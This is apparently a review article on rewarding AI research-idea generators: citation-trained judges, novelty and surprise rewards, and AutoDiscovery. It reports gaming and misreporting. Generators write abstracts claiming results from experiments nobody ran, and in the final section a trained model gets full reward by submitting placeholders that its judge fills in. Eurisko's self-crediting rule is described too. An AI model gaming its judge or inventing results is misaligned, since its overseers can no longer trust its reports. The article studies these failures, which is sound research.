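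A judge could do well on old papers by remembering how famous they became. In one comparison, the large judge's reasoning included a specific citation count for a well-known software library. The 2025 papers are a better test. On those that appeared after the judges' base models were released, the two judges were still right 80.4% and 81.4% of the time.

Two further tests checked for other shortcuts, one using 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and the other using 245 pairs on closely related topics. Training raised accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points in these tests, so the judge must have learned more than which authors or broad topics are popular. It still uses popularity when it can, though. For example, it correctly chose Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models over a paper about extracting information from documents, partly for the report's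 "brand power".

### Rewarding ideas by tournament

In the second stage, the generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. It writes eight of these for each paper. The small judge compares every idea with every other, which takes 28 comparisons, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

r = wins / (G − 1)

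where G is the number of ideas in the group. Training used 4,000 papers, which means 32,000 ideas and 112,000 comparisons in a single pass, far more than scientists could make.

GRPO then rescales the rewards within the group to get each idea's advantage, which sets how strongly the update favours or discourages that idea. If there are four ideas and the judge ranks them consistently, the average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.373.

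| Idea | Wins | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | +0.50 | +1.34 |
| B | 2 | 2/3 | +0.17 | +0.45 |
| C | 1 | 1/3 | −0.17 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −1.34 |

The update makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely, even if all four ideas are poor. Every comparison produces exactly one win, so the average reward stays at one half throughout training. A builder therefore needs another way to measure whether the ideas are improving.

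Tong and colleagues chose comparisons because there is no agreed scale for scoring a single idea. Comparisons also limit the effect of one greatly overrated idea. In a group of four, it can win only three comparisons, so it doesn't hide the differences among the other three ideas. But comparisons don't help when the judge overrates a whole type of idea.

### How much did the generator improve?

Tong and colleagues compared each trained generator with the same model before training. Both versions proposed a follow-up idea for each of 200 papers, and a panel of GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the better idea by majority vote. The larger trained generator won 81.5% of the comparisons and the smaller one won 76.5%. On 200 papers published after the training period, the larger won 83.0% and the smaller 76.0%.

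These win rates show that the generators learned to write ideas that language models prefer. Nobody carried out the ideas, and a proposal that looks better on paper can turn out worse when tried. Like the judge used in training, the panel had to pick which of two papers has the higher citation count. It picks correctly 84.4% of the time on real papers, but that doesn't establish how well it judges ideas from a generator trained on the same question.

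The citation data seem to account for only part of the improvement. Tong and colleagues also trained the larger generator against the small judge before the judge was trained on any citation data. That generator won 73.0% of its comparisons with the original model on the first set of papers and 70.5% on the later papers. Measured from the 50% that two equal models would get, its lead was about three quarters of the lead achieved with the citation-trained judge on the first set and about three fifths on the second. Language models may already contain a lot of information about what scientists cite, or the judge and the panel may favor the same style of writing. This experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

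The larger generator's average win rate against ideas from GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 30.3% to 54.2%. It beat GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 but lost to Gemini 3 Pro. The same three models made up the panel that judged the ideas.

Presenting ideas as abstracts also leads the generator to make up results, because the prompt asks for a typical academic abstract and those usually report results. One published example proposes a new way to train reasoning models, then states that the method found more correct answers in mathematics and coding, although nobody had run it. The generator wrote such claims before training too. The judge was trained on abstracts of finished papers, which normally had real results to report, so it was not trained to penalize made-up ones.

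### Separating the idea from its results

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, criticise RLCF's judge for being sensitive to surface cues such as the phrasing of results and the popularity of a topic. They used a language model to extract a research goal and an idea from each of about 100,000 computer science papers, leaving out the results. They then sorted the papers into five classes by citations per year, from almost none to 40 or more.

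Given a goal and an idea, the reward model predicts the idea's class. It was exactly right 48.0% of the time and within one class 90.6% of the time, compared with 27.7% and 75.3% for GPT-5. During reinforcement learning, the generator produces four ideas for one goal, and each gets a reward from 0 to 5 based on its predicted class. If all four are placed in the lowest class, their rewards are equal and GRPO gets no training signal from them, whereas a tournament would still have picked a winner.

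Three GPT models then compared the generated idea with the real one for each of 7,472 goals and decided whether the generated idea was impactful. By majority vote, 30.66% of the original model's ideas were impactful, compared with 26.61% after it had learned to imitate the ideas in real papers and 51.66% after reinforcement learning. All three evaluators rated the model trained with reinforcement learning best, but GPT-4.1 accepted 81.8% of its ideas and GPT-5.1 only 19.9%.

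This method reduces the problem of surface cues but doesn't eliminate it. Each paper supplies one goal and one idea, so the data rarely if ever includes two ideas for the same goal with different citation counts. The reward model can therefore predict part of the label from the goal's popularity. Popularity cancels out during reinforcement learning because all four ideas share a goal, but it can raise the 48% accuracy, which then overstates how well the model can rank those ideas.

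Invented results also reappeared. In the example that Kale and colleagues discuss at length, the trained generator proposes a system for detecting faked faces. The proposal names the system and several modules, and includes a claim of state-of-the-art performance on two datasets. The researchers describe the trained model's ideas as more concrete and easier to implement than the original model's. That may be a real improvement, but a generator can also make a proposal look concrete by naming more parts.

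### What citations measure besides merit

Scientists cite papers they build on, but also papers they happen to know about. *From Newborn to Impact* (2025) predicts a new paper's citations from the authors' reputation, the journal or conference's prestige, how fashionable the topic is, and how clearly the title and abstract are written. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) adjusts citation counts for how widely the authors were cited before, because well-known authors get more citations for the same work (the Matthew effect).

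Training an idea generator on citations will push it toward fashionable topics and polished abstracts wherever these are easier to achieve than a better idea. Citations also depend on the author's fame and the journal's prestige, which the generator can't change. Matching pairs by author or topic removes some of this bias from the data, but doesn't stop the generator from exploiting what remains.

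Groups of academics usually define research quality by rigour, originality and significance rather than citations, according to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025). Peer reviewers' opinions only partly match citation counts. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found a correlation of 0.568 between human review scores and citations for 126 papers. The best of its language-model methods, which scored several papers together, reached 0.380. Among accepted papers alone, four of the five language-model methods showed no significant correlation with citations. Earlier work that it cites found that human scores had a correlation with citations of only 0.17 among papers accepted as posters and 0.22 among those rejected or withdrawn. Much of the overall agreement may therefore come from the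 difference between accepted and rejected papers, and acceptance itself makes a paper more visible.

RLCF's large judge chose the paper with the better review score in 88.5% of pairs from a machine-learning conference. Each pair contained one paper from the top tenth and one from the bottom tenth, and their scores typically differed by about six points on a ten-point scale. But an agent choosing among its own ideas would usually have to compare ideas that are much closer in quality.

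An outside test, *FAME* (Ding, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable. It asked language models, including RLCF's judge, to rank papers in three fast-moving areas of machine learning by their later impact, measured by a combination of citations, software popularity and online attention. The judges' correlations with actual impact varied widely from month to month. The task was harder than RLCF's own tests because the models had to rank papers within narrow areas, and the papers were not selected in pairs with large gaps in impact.

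Ding and colleagues did better, with an average correlation above 0.5, by estimating the direction in which each topic was moving. They represent a topic's position at time t as a point μ(t), and score a new paper at position z by

score = cos(z − μ(t), μ′(t))

where μ′(t) is the topic's direction of travel. A paper scores 1 if it lies exactly in that direction and −1 if it lies in the opposite one. That is a sensible way to forecast attention, but an agent trained on this score would learn to propose the next step along a path its field is already taking. A good question that leads elsewhere would score badly.

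Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers receive few citations at first and become influential much later, and their labels would count such papers as failures in the meantime. The meaning of the labels may also change. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) reports that language models favor already popular papers when choosing citations, at least in the computer science conferences it studied. If scientists let models choose more of their references, a judge trained on citations will partly learn other models' preferences.

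One alternative is to train a judge to predict which of two ideas will work better in experiments, as *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) does. This label is more directly tied to whether an idea works. However, reinforcement learning alone led to reward hacking and incomplete reasoning, so the researchers first fine-tuned the judge on examples of reasoning.

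### Learning one scientist's taste

Citations combine the choices of many people, whereas a scientist using a research agent may want ideas that suit their own interests. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, separate the assessment of a proposal from how much a particular person values each of its qualities. A language model scores every proposal on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. The preference between two proposals is then

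U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆ + adjustments

where each x is the difference between their scores on one criterion and each w is the weight the researcher gives it. The adjustments are rules for particular circumstances. A positive U means that the researcher should prefer the first proposal.

Suppose the first proposal scores two points higher than the second for novelty and one point lower for generality, and the two are otherwise equal. For someone who weights both criteria at 1, U is 2 − 1 = 1, so they prefer the first proposal. For someone who weights novelty at 0.3 and generality at 1, U is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so they prefer the second.

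The system starts with weights and rules meant to represent researchers in general. Its scoring instructions and rules are developed using a "teacher" model, which is given information about what happened after each proposal, including later papers and citations. The teacher uses this information to correct the instructions of a "student" model that is given only the proposal. Once a researcher has made a few choices, the system adjusts the weights and adds rules for that researcher.

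Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 15 pairs of proposals to personalise the system and another 10 to test it. The personalised system scored 0.693. A score of 1 would mean predicting every choice correctly, and choices made with more confidence count for more. A language model given the same 15 choices in a prompt scored 0.479. But the general weights and rules alone scored 0.680, so personalising them added only 0.013, roughly the value of one of the 70 test comparisons. The gain was larger with a weaker language model, from 0.538 to 0.613.

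Even so, two of the researchers made opposite choices on some of the same pairs, so no single ranking could satisfy both. The results also depended on the starting model. When Fan and colleagues replaced their general model with RLCF's judge and personalised it in the same way, the score was 0.644, and a judge that scores proposals against a rubric gave 0.667. Fifteen choices evidently weren't enough to overcome the starting judge's preferences.

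In a separate trial, 20 researchers from quantum science, computer science, statistics and medicine explored proposals ranked by the personalised system and by a language model given the same record of their choices. When the two rankings disagreed and the researcher showed more interest in one proposal than the other, the personalised system had ranked that proposal higher 68.4% of the time. Interest meant opening, refining or adopting a proposal, so the trial measured what researchers wanted to explore, not whether the research succeeded.

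Fan and colleagues used their system to rank proposals and did not train a generator on it. Training one would be risky, because 15 choices are too few to predict from them how a person would react to most of the ideas a generator might discover during training.

### Paying for distance from published work

A reward can also leave out human preferences and pay only for being different. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) does this with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. For each idea, the program searches online for four related papers and calculates the cosine similarity between the idea and each paper, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The novelty score and reward are

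S = 10 × (1 − average similarity), limited to the range 0 to 10

r = 1 if S > 5, otherwise 0

The idea gets another point if it follows the required format. The generator writes eight ideas per question, and GRPO trains it on the same questions it has to answer. The method's main attraction is that it doesn't need correct answers.

In the experiment, the average novelty score of ideas from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rose from 49.36 to 62.06. The training rewarded novelty, so the rise shows that the training worked, but not that the ideas became more useful. The paper illustrates the change with a question about predicting the three-dimensional structure of RNA. Before training, the model combined two standard tools. Afterwards, it proposed a "dual-branch transformer", a differentiable physics engine and a module for estimating confidence. Kale and colleagues' example shows a similar change,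 although their reward was based on citations. Two hand-picked examples are weak evidence, but both kinds of training may teach a model to add technical components.

The formula would also reward some plainly bad ideas. An idea that nearly copies one of the four papers and has little to do with the rest might have similarities of 0.95, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.30. The average is 0.475, so S is 5.25 and the idea gets the full reward. An idea that extends all four papers, with similarities of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, has an average of 0.55 and gets no reward. Measuring the distance to the closest paper would catch the near-copy, but not an old idea reworded in another field's vocabulary or a nonsensical proposal, such as predicting RNA structure from the weather.

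Unlike novelty search, this method keeps no archive of earlier candidates. It compares ideas only with papers found online, so the generator can earn the reward repeatedly with the same unusual idea. The threshold provides some protection, because moving further from those papers earns no extra reward once S exceeds 5.

The paper warns that rewarding novelty alone risks ungrounded or implausible ideas, and recommends adding rewards for rigour or feasibility. Existing models were already weak on feasibility in its tests, where the best score was 22.9, compared with 51.4 for effectiveness. Unlike distance from four papers, feasibility can't be measured from an embedding, so a reward for it would need either another judge or an attempt to carry out the idea.

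## Can surprise at experimental results replace a judge's verdict?

A builder can reward an agent for how far the result of testing an idea departs from what a language model expected, so no judge has to rate the idea. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that explores datasets this way. Its results contradicted people's expectations far more often than those of a search guided by a model's ratings of interestingness. But people found its hypotheses no more interesting or useful, and a later study showed that this reward often counts one discovery several times.

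The user gives AutoDiscovery a dataset and a description of it, but no research question. One language-model agent plans an experiment and another states a hypothesis that predicts the outcome. Other agents write the Python code, fix errors and check that the code followed the plan. The experiments are new analyses of existing data, so they take about 75 seconds on average.

Agarwal and colleagues chose surprise because scientists often disagree about what is interesting, which makes a model's imitation of their ratings unreliable. They also cite earlier evidence that improbable research tends to have more impact.

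### Measuring a change in belief

AutoDiscovery compares a model's belief in a hypothesis before and after the hypothesis is tested. It measures belief by prompting the model with the same question repeatedly and counting how often the model answers "true".

1. Ask the model n times whether the hypothesis is true, and count the "true" answers, k₁.
2. Run the experiment.
3. Show the model the results, ask n more times, and count the "true" answers again, k₂.

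The program turns these counts into two Beta distributions. Beta(a, b) describes an uncertain probability. Its mean is a / (a + b), and it gets narrower as a and b grow.

before = Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)

after = Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + (n − k₁) + (n − k₂))

Bayesian surprise is the distance between the two, which the program measures by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = ∫ after(θ) × ln[after(θ) / before(θ)] dθ

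where θ is the probability that the data support the hypothesis. A result counts as a surprise only if the mean also crosses or reaches 0.5, or moves away from exactly 0.5. The search receives a reward of 1 for a surprise and 0 for anything else.

Suppose the model answers "true" 8 times out of 10 before the test and once out of 10 afterwards. Its belief moves from Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 0.75, to Beta(10, 12), with a mean of 0.45. The divergence is about 2.43 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm), and the mean has crossed 0.5, so this result counts as a surprise. The table compares it with three other cases.

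| "True" before | "True" after | Mean before | Mean after | Divergence | Surprise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 2.43 | yes |
| 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.58 | no |
| 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.26 | yes |
| 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 4.71 | no |

The last two rows show a weakness of this rule. The formula weights the answers from before and after the test equally. A model that goes from certainty to almost complete disbelief earns nothing, because the mean only falls to 0.55, whereas a model that goes from slightly favouring a claim to slightly doubting it earns the full reward. The search is therefore rewarded for looking for hypotheses the model was unsure about to begin with.

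Agarwal and colleagues kept the earlier answers in the formula because the model's new answers tend not to reflect its previous belief once it is given evidence. GPT-4o's belief that health strongly predicts lifespan started at 0.96. After the researchers gave it 25 statements in favour and 25 against, its new answers alone gave a belief of 0.51, as if there had been no earlier belief, while combining them with the earlier answers gave 0.74.

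They revised the scoring in February 2026. The model now chooses among five answers from "definitely false" to "definitely true", because it may otherwise answer "true" nearly every time when it rates a claim as only probably true. It can also decline to comment, which separates ignorance from balanced evidence. The reward now grows with the change in the mean, so the last case in the table would get the largest reward (for a change of 0.37) and the third the smallest (0.08).

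### Searching for surprises

AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree, where each new hypothesis builds on the experiments along one branch. To decide which branch to extend, the original version gave each one the score

score = s / v + C × √(2 ln(V) / v)

where s is the number of surprises found in the branch, v is the number of visits to it, V is the number of visits to its parent, and C sets how much the search favours branches it has rarely visited. Suppose C is 1 and the parent has 24 visits. A branch with 8 surprises in 20 visits scores 0.40 + 0.56 = 0.96. A branch with 1 surprise in 4 visits scores 0.25 + 1.26 = 1.51, so the search tries that one next. This method, Monte Carlo tree search, is common in game-playing programs.

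The researchers tested tree search on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses per dataset. With GPT-4o, it found 5–29% more surprises than four simpler searches and came first on 17 of the datasets. Of the two simpler searches that didn't use a tree, one proposed every hypothesis independently and the other followed a single line of experiments. With o4-mini, a model that reasons before answering, tree search did no better than always extending the most successful branch.

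These counts show that the search is good at finding results that change the model's own beliefs, which is what the reward measures. Such surprises aren't rare. Agarwal and colleagues also wrote a conventional program that ran simple statistical tests on up to a million subgroups in under ten minutes. After a language model removed duplicates, the program's output still contained an average of 109 surprises.

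### What people thought of the hypotheses

To find out whether people would be surprised too, the researchers ran the same tree search with four different rewards. One was the shift in belief. The other three were the shares of "yes" answers the model gave when asked whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. Three people then rated each of 1,620 hypotheses from four datasets. The table gives their average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

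| Reward that guided the search | Human surprise | Human interest | Human usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in belief after the test | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model calls it surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model calls it interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model calls it useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The first column is strong evidence that a model's change in belief can predict people's surprise. The comparison with the other rewards is less informative. The survey asked people how likely they thought each hypothesis was to be true, not whether a result surprised them, so "human surprise" evidently means that the result went against their answer. A reward based on the result has a natural advantage in predicting this over one based on the question "is this hypothesis interesting to you?" Language models also learn their expectations from human writing, so a result that contradicts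 a model's expectations will often contradict people's too.

The raters, whom the paper calls domain experts, were recruited through an online survey service. They had a master's degree or PhD in mathematics, computing, engineering or a natural science, but didn't need training in the dataset's own field. They typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis. Familiarity with the subject made little difference to the surprise rating, which was 0.64 among those who knew the subject least and 0.62 among those who knew it best.

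People's ratings of interest and usefulness hardly differed between the rewards. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that both qualities are too subjective to measure reliably, and that automatic versions are unlikely to help guide a search. But the survey asked people about the hypothesis, not its result, and nearly every hypothesis may sound worth testing to someone who has a minute to consider it. We therefore can't tell from the study whether people would have found the surprising results more interesting. Still, rewarding surprise did not produce hypotheses that people considered more worth knowing about, and a judge of interestingness is supposed to find such hypotheses.

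Scientists have since used the system on their own data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which helped develop it, released a hosted version in February 2026. Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026) reports more than 46,000 hypotheses by late May. In one breast cancer dataset, the system found that mutations in the gene TP53 were rarer than expected among patients with mutations in another gene, PIK3CA. The model's belief rose from 0.50 to 0.82, and the collaborating oncologists found this striking. Ai2 also reports that several of the system's social-science findings appeared in a peer-reviewed paper after independent verification. These cases show that some surprising results are worth following up, but they don't show how many are.

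### Paying twice for one discovery

AutoDiscovery can reward what is essentially the same surprise many times, because the program asks for the model's initial belief in each hypothesis without telling it what earlier experiments found. Suppose the model expects autumn feeding to help bee colonies, and the data show that fed colonies die more often. The agent earns a reward for that surprise, and can then earn another each time it tests the same claim for northern hives, southern hives and hives with old queens. A scientist who had learned the first result would be less surprised by the later ones. Curious agents have a similar problem with a noisy television, which stays unpredictable however long they watch it.

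In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) showed experts in neuroscience and social science some of AutoDiscovery's hypotheses, each with the five most similar earlier hypotheses and their results. The experts considered 29.54% of the surprises in neuroscience (13 of 44) and 25% in social science (8 of 32) to be substantially implied by earlier discoveries. The samples are small, and the paper doesn't yet report how many experts took part.

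The researchers then let the model read earlier results before stating its initial belief. They tested this on five datasets, with 200 hypotheses per run, and counted a surprise whenever the average answer moved by at least 0.3. Runs with fixed initial beliefs averaged 85.1 surprises. Letting the model first read the 25 most similar earlier findings reduced that average by 31.8, while letting it read the entire history reduced it by only 28.2, so choosing relevant findings worked better than supplying everything.

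The paper describes about 37.5% of the original surprises as spurious, but this is a net figure. The earlier findings removed 53.5% of them and created new ones equal to 16% of the original number. Some of the new surprises may be real discoveries that only make sense in light of the earlier results. Others may have arisen because earlier findings misled the model. An earlier false finding could also make a related false claim look expected.

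Rewarding surprise relative to the updated beliefs, with no other change, led the search to test different hypotheses but barely changed the number of surprises by the updated measure. The reward determined which branch the search extended, but the program picked at random from the hypotheses the model had written for that branch. If most of them repeated earlier discoveries, a better reward couldn't change what the search tested next.

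Agarwal and colleagues therefore changed how the program chooses hypotheses, in three ways.

- It discards a hypothesis if reading earlier findings moves the model's belief in it by more than 0.2, since those findings probably give away the answer.
- Of the remaining hypotheses, it picks the one least similar in meaning to those already tested.
- It removes near-duplicates during the search instead of at the end.

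Each rule catches hypotheses the others miss. The opposite of a claim the agent has just tested may be far from most other hypotheses, but the earlier result already settles it, so the first rule discards it. A reworded version of an unsurprising claim doesn't change the model's belief, so only the duplicate check catches it.

Together, the changes produced 30.63% more surprises by the updated measure, or about 41 more per run of 500 hypotheses. About half of this gain came from removing duplicates. The result was similar when the researchers kept all three changes but went back to the old reward, so nearly all of the improvement came from the choice of hypotheses rather than the reward.

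The first rule can discard claims that are worth testing. Suppose earlier findings raise the model's belief in a false claim from 0.5 to 0.9. Testing the claim would correct the mistake and produce a large surprise, but the rule discards it because the belief moved by 0.4. In the experiments, claims on which the belief had moved a lot were less likely to remain surprising than claims on which it had barely moved, so the rule helped on average. The researchers acknowledge that their method may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting when evidence conflicts.

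### Does the agent learn from its surprises?

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) argues that most language-model agents that researchers call curious are only sampling. Raising the randomness of a model's output, or generating many candidates and keeping the best, changes which ideas the model writes but doesn't improve the agent's predictions about the world.

They propose five requirements for a curious agent. The fifth applies only if the agent is also open-ended.

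1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve because of what it observes during the current run.
3. It chooses actions partly by where it expects its predictions to improve.
4. It keeps the improvement after the observations have left the model's context window, the text it can read at once.
5. It chooses for itself what to investigate.

For example, an agent studying a new material could write many varied hypotheses and test them in any order. A curious agent would instead keep several competing hypotheses, work out what each one predicts, and run the experiment whose outcome would best tell them apart.

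Amayuelas and colleagues count AutoDiscovery among the few systems that choose actions to learn. They note that its results stay in the search tree rather than updating a model, and that people still supply the datasets, so it falls short of the fifth requirement.

The follow-up study suggests judging the original AutoDiscovery more harshly on the second requirement. That version used past surprises to choose a branch, but its initial belief in a hypothesis was the same whether it had run one experiment or 499. Amayuelas and colleagues propose testing whether an agent's predictions improve more than those of a control agent that hasn't seen the observations. The original AutoDiscovery can't pass this test because its experiments don't change its initial beliefs. The version that reads earlier findings comes closer to passing, because those findings brought its initial beliefs nearer to the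 eventual results.

The model's weights may not have to change as well. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that an agent could meet their requirements with an external memory, but they expect this to be limiting at scale because memory can only affect the model through the context window. A dataset with a few hundred tested hypotheses may not reach that limit, but a research programme lasting years probably would.

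### Rejecting guesses that nobody held

A large shift in belief can mean that the agent has found something, or only that it has corrected a bad guess. In *STATEFUL DISCOVERY*, Chen, Liu and Yang (2026) criticise AutoDiscovery for rewarding both equally. Their example is a dataset on whether hurricanes with more feminine names cause more deaths.

One of AutoDiscovery's highest-scoring results was a drop, from 0.73 to 0.26, in the model's belief that property damage has a U-shaped relation to how feminine a hurricane's name is. Three of the four results that Chen and colleagues show were rejections like this. Their own system attributed the apparent link between names and deaths to the period when hurricanes had only female names, which included several catastrophic storms. That conclusion explains the pattern, whereas rejecting the U-shape only rules out one of many possible descriptions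 of it.

Ai2 defends counting rejections on the grounds that evidence against a claim can be especially valuable when it contradicts prevailing wisdom. That is a good reason to reward an agent for rejecting a claim that scientists believe, but not for rejecting one it has just invented. Rewarding only confirmed hypotheses wouldn't help, because the agent could reverse the wording and "confirm" that there is no U-shaped relation. The value of the result depends on whether anybody had a reason to expect otherwise, and the shift in one model's belief doesn't measure that.

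Chen and colleagues also compared the systems on 40 datasets, allowing each system 40 runs of code per dataset. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave every final claim two scores from 1 to 5, one for how well the evidence supported it and one for how much it added to a basic first analysis. To count as high-quality, a claim had to score at least 4 on both.

| System | Final claims | High-quality claims | Share | Cost per dataset |
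|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDiscovery | 387 | 36 | 9.3% | $0.83 |
| Plain coding agent | 381 | 47 | 12.3% | $0.22 |
| StatefulDiscovery | 261 | 64 | 24.5% | $0.55 |

AutoDiscovery did worse than an agent that was simply told to look for interesting findings and support them with evidence. However, 40 runs are few for a tree search designed for hundreds of hypotheses, and Chen and colleagues were testing their own system. The results were also rated by a language-model judge, the kind of judge that surprise was supposed to replace. Two people with suitable training scored a sample of the claims, and their average scores correlated with the judge's at 0.78 for added value and 0.69 for support, so the judge's scores weren't arbitrary.

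StatefulDiscovery also uses surprise, but to prompt more work rather than as a reward. Before each analysis, the agent writes down what it expects. If the result is very different and the current investigation is otherwise settled, the surprise can become a new pattern to investigate. If the investigation isn't settled, the agent treats the surprise as a reason to check the analysis or run more tests. For each pattern, the agent also keeps a main hypothesis, alternative explanations and data-error checks, and compares them before making a claim. The experiments didn't test how much the surprise signal contributed.

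### Whose surprise is it?

AutoDiscovery measures the surprise of one language model. A result may be surprising to GPT-4o because it contradicts what researchers across a field believe, or because GPT-4o lacks knowledge the field has had for decades. Agarwal and colleagues say they aim to extend the model's knowledge, which they expect to approach people's as models improve. They also suggest using the scientific literature when measuring the model's surprise. This would reduce rediscoveries but bring back the problem of deciding which papers count as having already made a claim.

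Better knowledge of the subject doesn't remove surprises that come from the dataset itself. Suppose a beekeeping dataset has a column called "treated" in which 1 means that the keeper refused treatment. A well-informed model would predict that hives marked 1 survive better, and the data would show the opposite. The agent's belief would shift a lot, but it would have learned only how the column was coded. A mistake in the analysis can have the same effect, and surprising results tend to be false more often than others. When some of the researchers checked 175 experiments on one dataset, they judged that about 98% of the programs followed their plans. But a program can follow its plan and still misread a column, and the paper also warns that the agents sometimes invent variables that aren't in the data.

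An agent could therefore earn reward by proposing claims that it misjudges. To some extent this is the purpose of the method, because the model can learn from such claims. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the correction matters to anyone, and it can be larger for overturning an opinion the model hardly had than for overturning a firm belief. Under the revised formula, with 30 answers before the test and 30 after, the largest possible shift is about 0.70. It occurs when the model declines to comment 25 times and says "definitely true" five times before the test, then says "definitely false" all 30 times after seeing the result. If it had said "definitely true" all 30 times beforehand, the same result would have shifted its belief by only 0.47.

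AutoDiscovery uses the reward only to steer a search. Training the hypothesis generator on it would be riskier, because the generator could learn to write about obscure variables and misleading column names, where the belief model guesses poorly. If the same model supplied both the hypotheses and the beliefs, training could also make it overconfident before each test, since a confident wrong answer allows a larger surprise. Keeping the belief model separate and unchanged would prevent the second problem but not the first. The follow-up study used GPT-4o to run the experiments and GPT-5-mini to state the beliefs. None of these studies trained a generator on the reward, so both problems are predictions.

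An older design makes it harder for a module to gain from its own mistakes. *Unsupervised Minimax* (Schmidhuber, 2019) reviews systems in which one network produces outputs, another predicts their effects, and each gains what the other loses. In a scheme Schmidhuber published in 1997, two modules had to agree on an experiment and then bet on its outcome. If their predictions differed, the one that was wrong lost reward to the one that was right. A module could refuse any experiment it didn't expect to gain from, so proposing claims it misjudged would only lose it reward.

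For a research agent, the two modules could be two language models with different training. A misleading column name would usually lead both models to the same wrong prediction, so neither would earn anything from it. But they would also earn nothing from a discovery that contradicted a prediction they shared. The bets reward experiments whose results one model predicts and the other doesn't, while scientists may most want the results that neither model predicts.

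## How do idea generators exploit their judges?

Programs found ways to inflate their own scores long before language models existed. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, searched for new concepts in fields from number theory to fleet design for a role-playing game. It also looked for new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. The program kept a record for each concept and heuristic, including its worth and its creator (Lenat, 1983, *EURISKO*). Eurisko adjusted these worths with experience. In the fleet game, it lowered one weapon's worth from 500 to 100, out of a maximum of 1,000, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*.

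Eurisko wrote a rule that quickly reached a worth of almost 999, although it discovered nothing. Whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. According to an article on LessWrong, this credit made the program use the rule more often. Lenat had Eurisko record discoverers so that it could identify which rules produced good results, but the rules could also write to those records.

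A language-model judge bases its score on text that the idea generator wrote. This gives the generator a lot of influence over the score, even though it usually can't edit the score directly.

### Getting the judge to supply the idea

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 14B, a fairly small open model, to propose ideas in response to research questions. They took each question from a published machine-learning paper and gave the judge that paper's abstract. The generator earned a reward of 1 if the judge decided its idea matched the paper's central method, and 0 otherwise. The researchers chose matching because they consider language models better at detecting similarity than novelty.

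Researchers tried more than 50 versions of the judge's instructions and read the generator's output as training went on. Some ideas grew far too long. Others were very specific about something irrelevant, or so vague that they had almost no content. In one case, the generator stopped proposing ideas and wrote placeholders such as "... your answer here ...", which earned the full reward in four steps.

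1. The generator submits a placeholder.
2. The judge, which has the question and the abstract in front of it, fills the gap with an idea of its own while reasoning.
3. The judge compares this idea with the abstract and finds a close match.
4. The generator receives a reward of 1.

The average reward stayed near zero for six passes through the training questions, then rose sharply to nearly 1 by the eleventh. Salimi and colleagues found the real cause by reading the rewarded outputs, and then changed the judge. The reward alone would have given the false impression that the generator had learned to do research.

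### What perfect precision on 177 cases shows

Their remedy is a panel of three copies of a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. Two "analysts" break the published idea and the generated one into their methodological parts and argue about whether the ideas match. An "evaluator" then reads the argument and decides.

The researchers compared judges on 177 cases from their training runs, including exploits. Seven experts labelled each case as a match or not. A judge's precision is the share of the cases it accepted that the experts labelled as matches. Its recall is the share of the experts' matches that it accepted.

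| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of embeddings | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Overlap of key terms | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Checklist of the method's parts | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| One model giving one verdict | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Review of novelty in several stages | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Panel of two analysts and an evaluator | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The panel's perfect score is based on few acceptances. Its reported accuracy of 78% implies that about 55 of the 177 cases were real matches and that the panel accepted about 17 of them. The single model accepted about 31 ideas, roughly five of them wrongly, so the rise from 0.85 to 1.00 means about five fewer mistakes. A panel with three analysts scored 0.962, which is equivalent to less than one mistake. A judge that was wrong in 16% of its acceptances would still have about a 5% chance of getting 17 in a row right.

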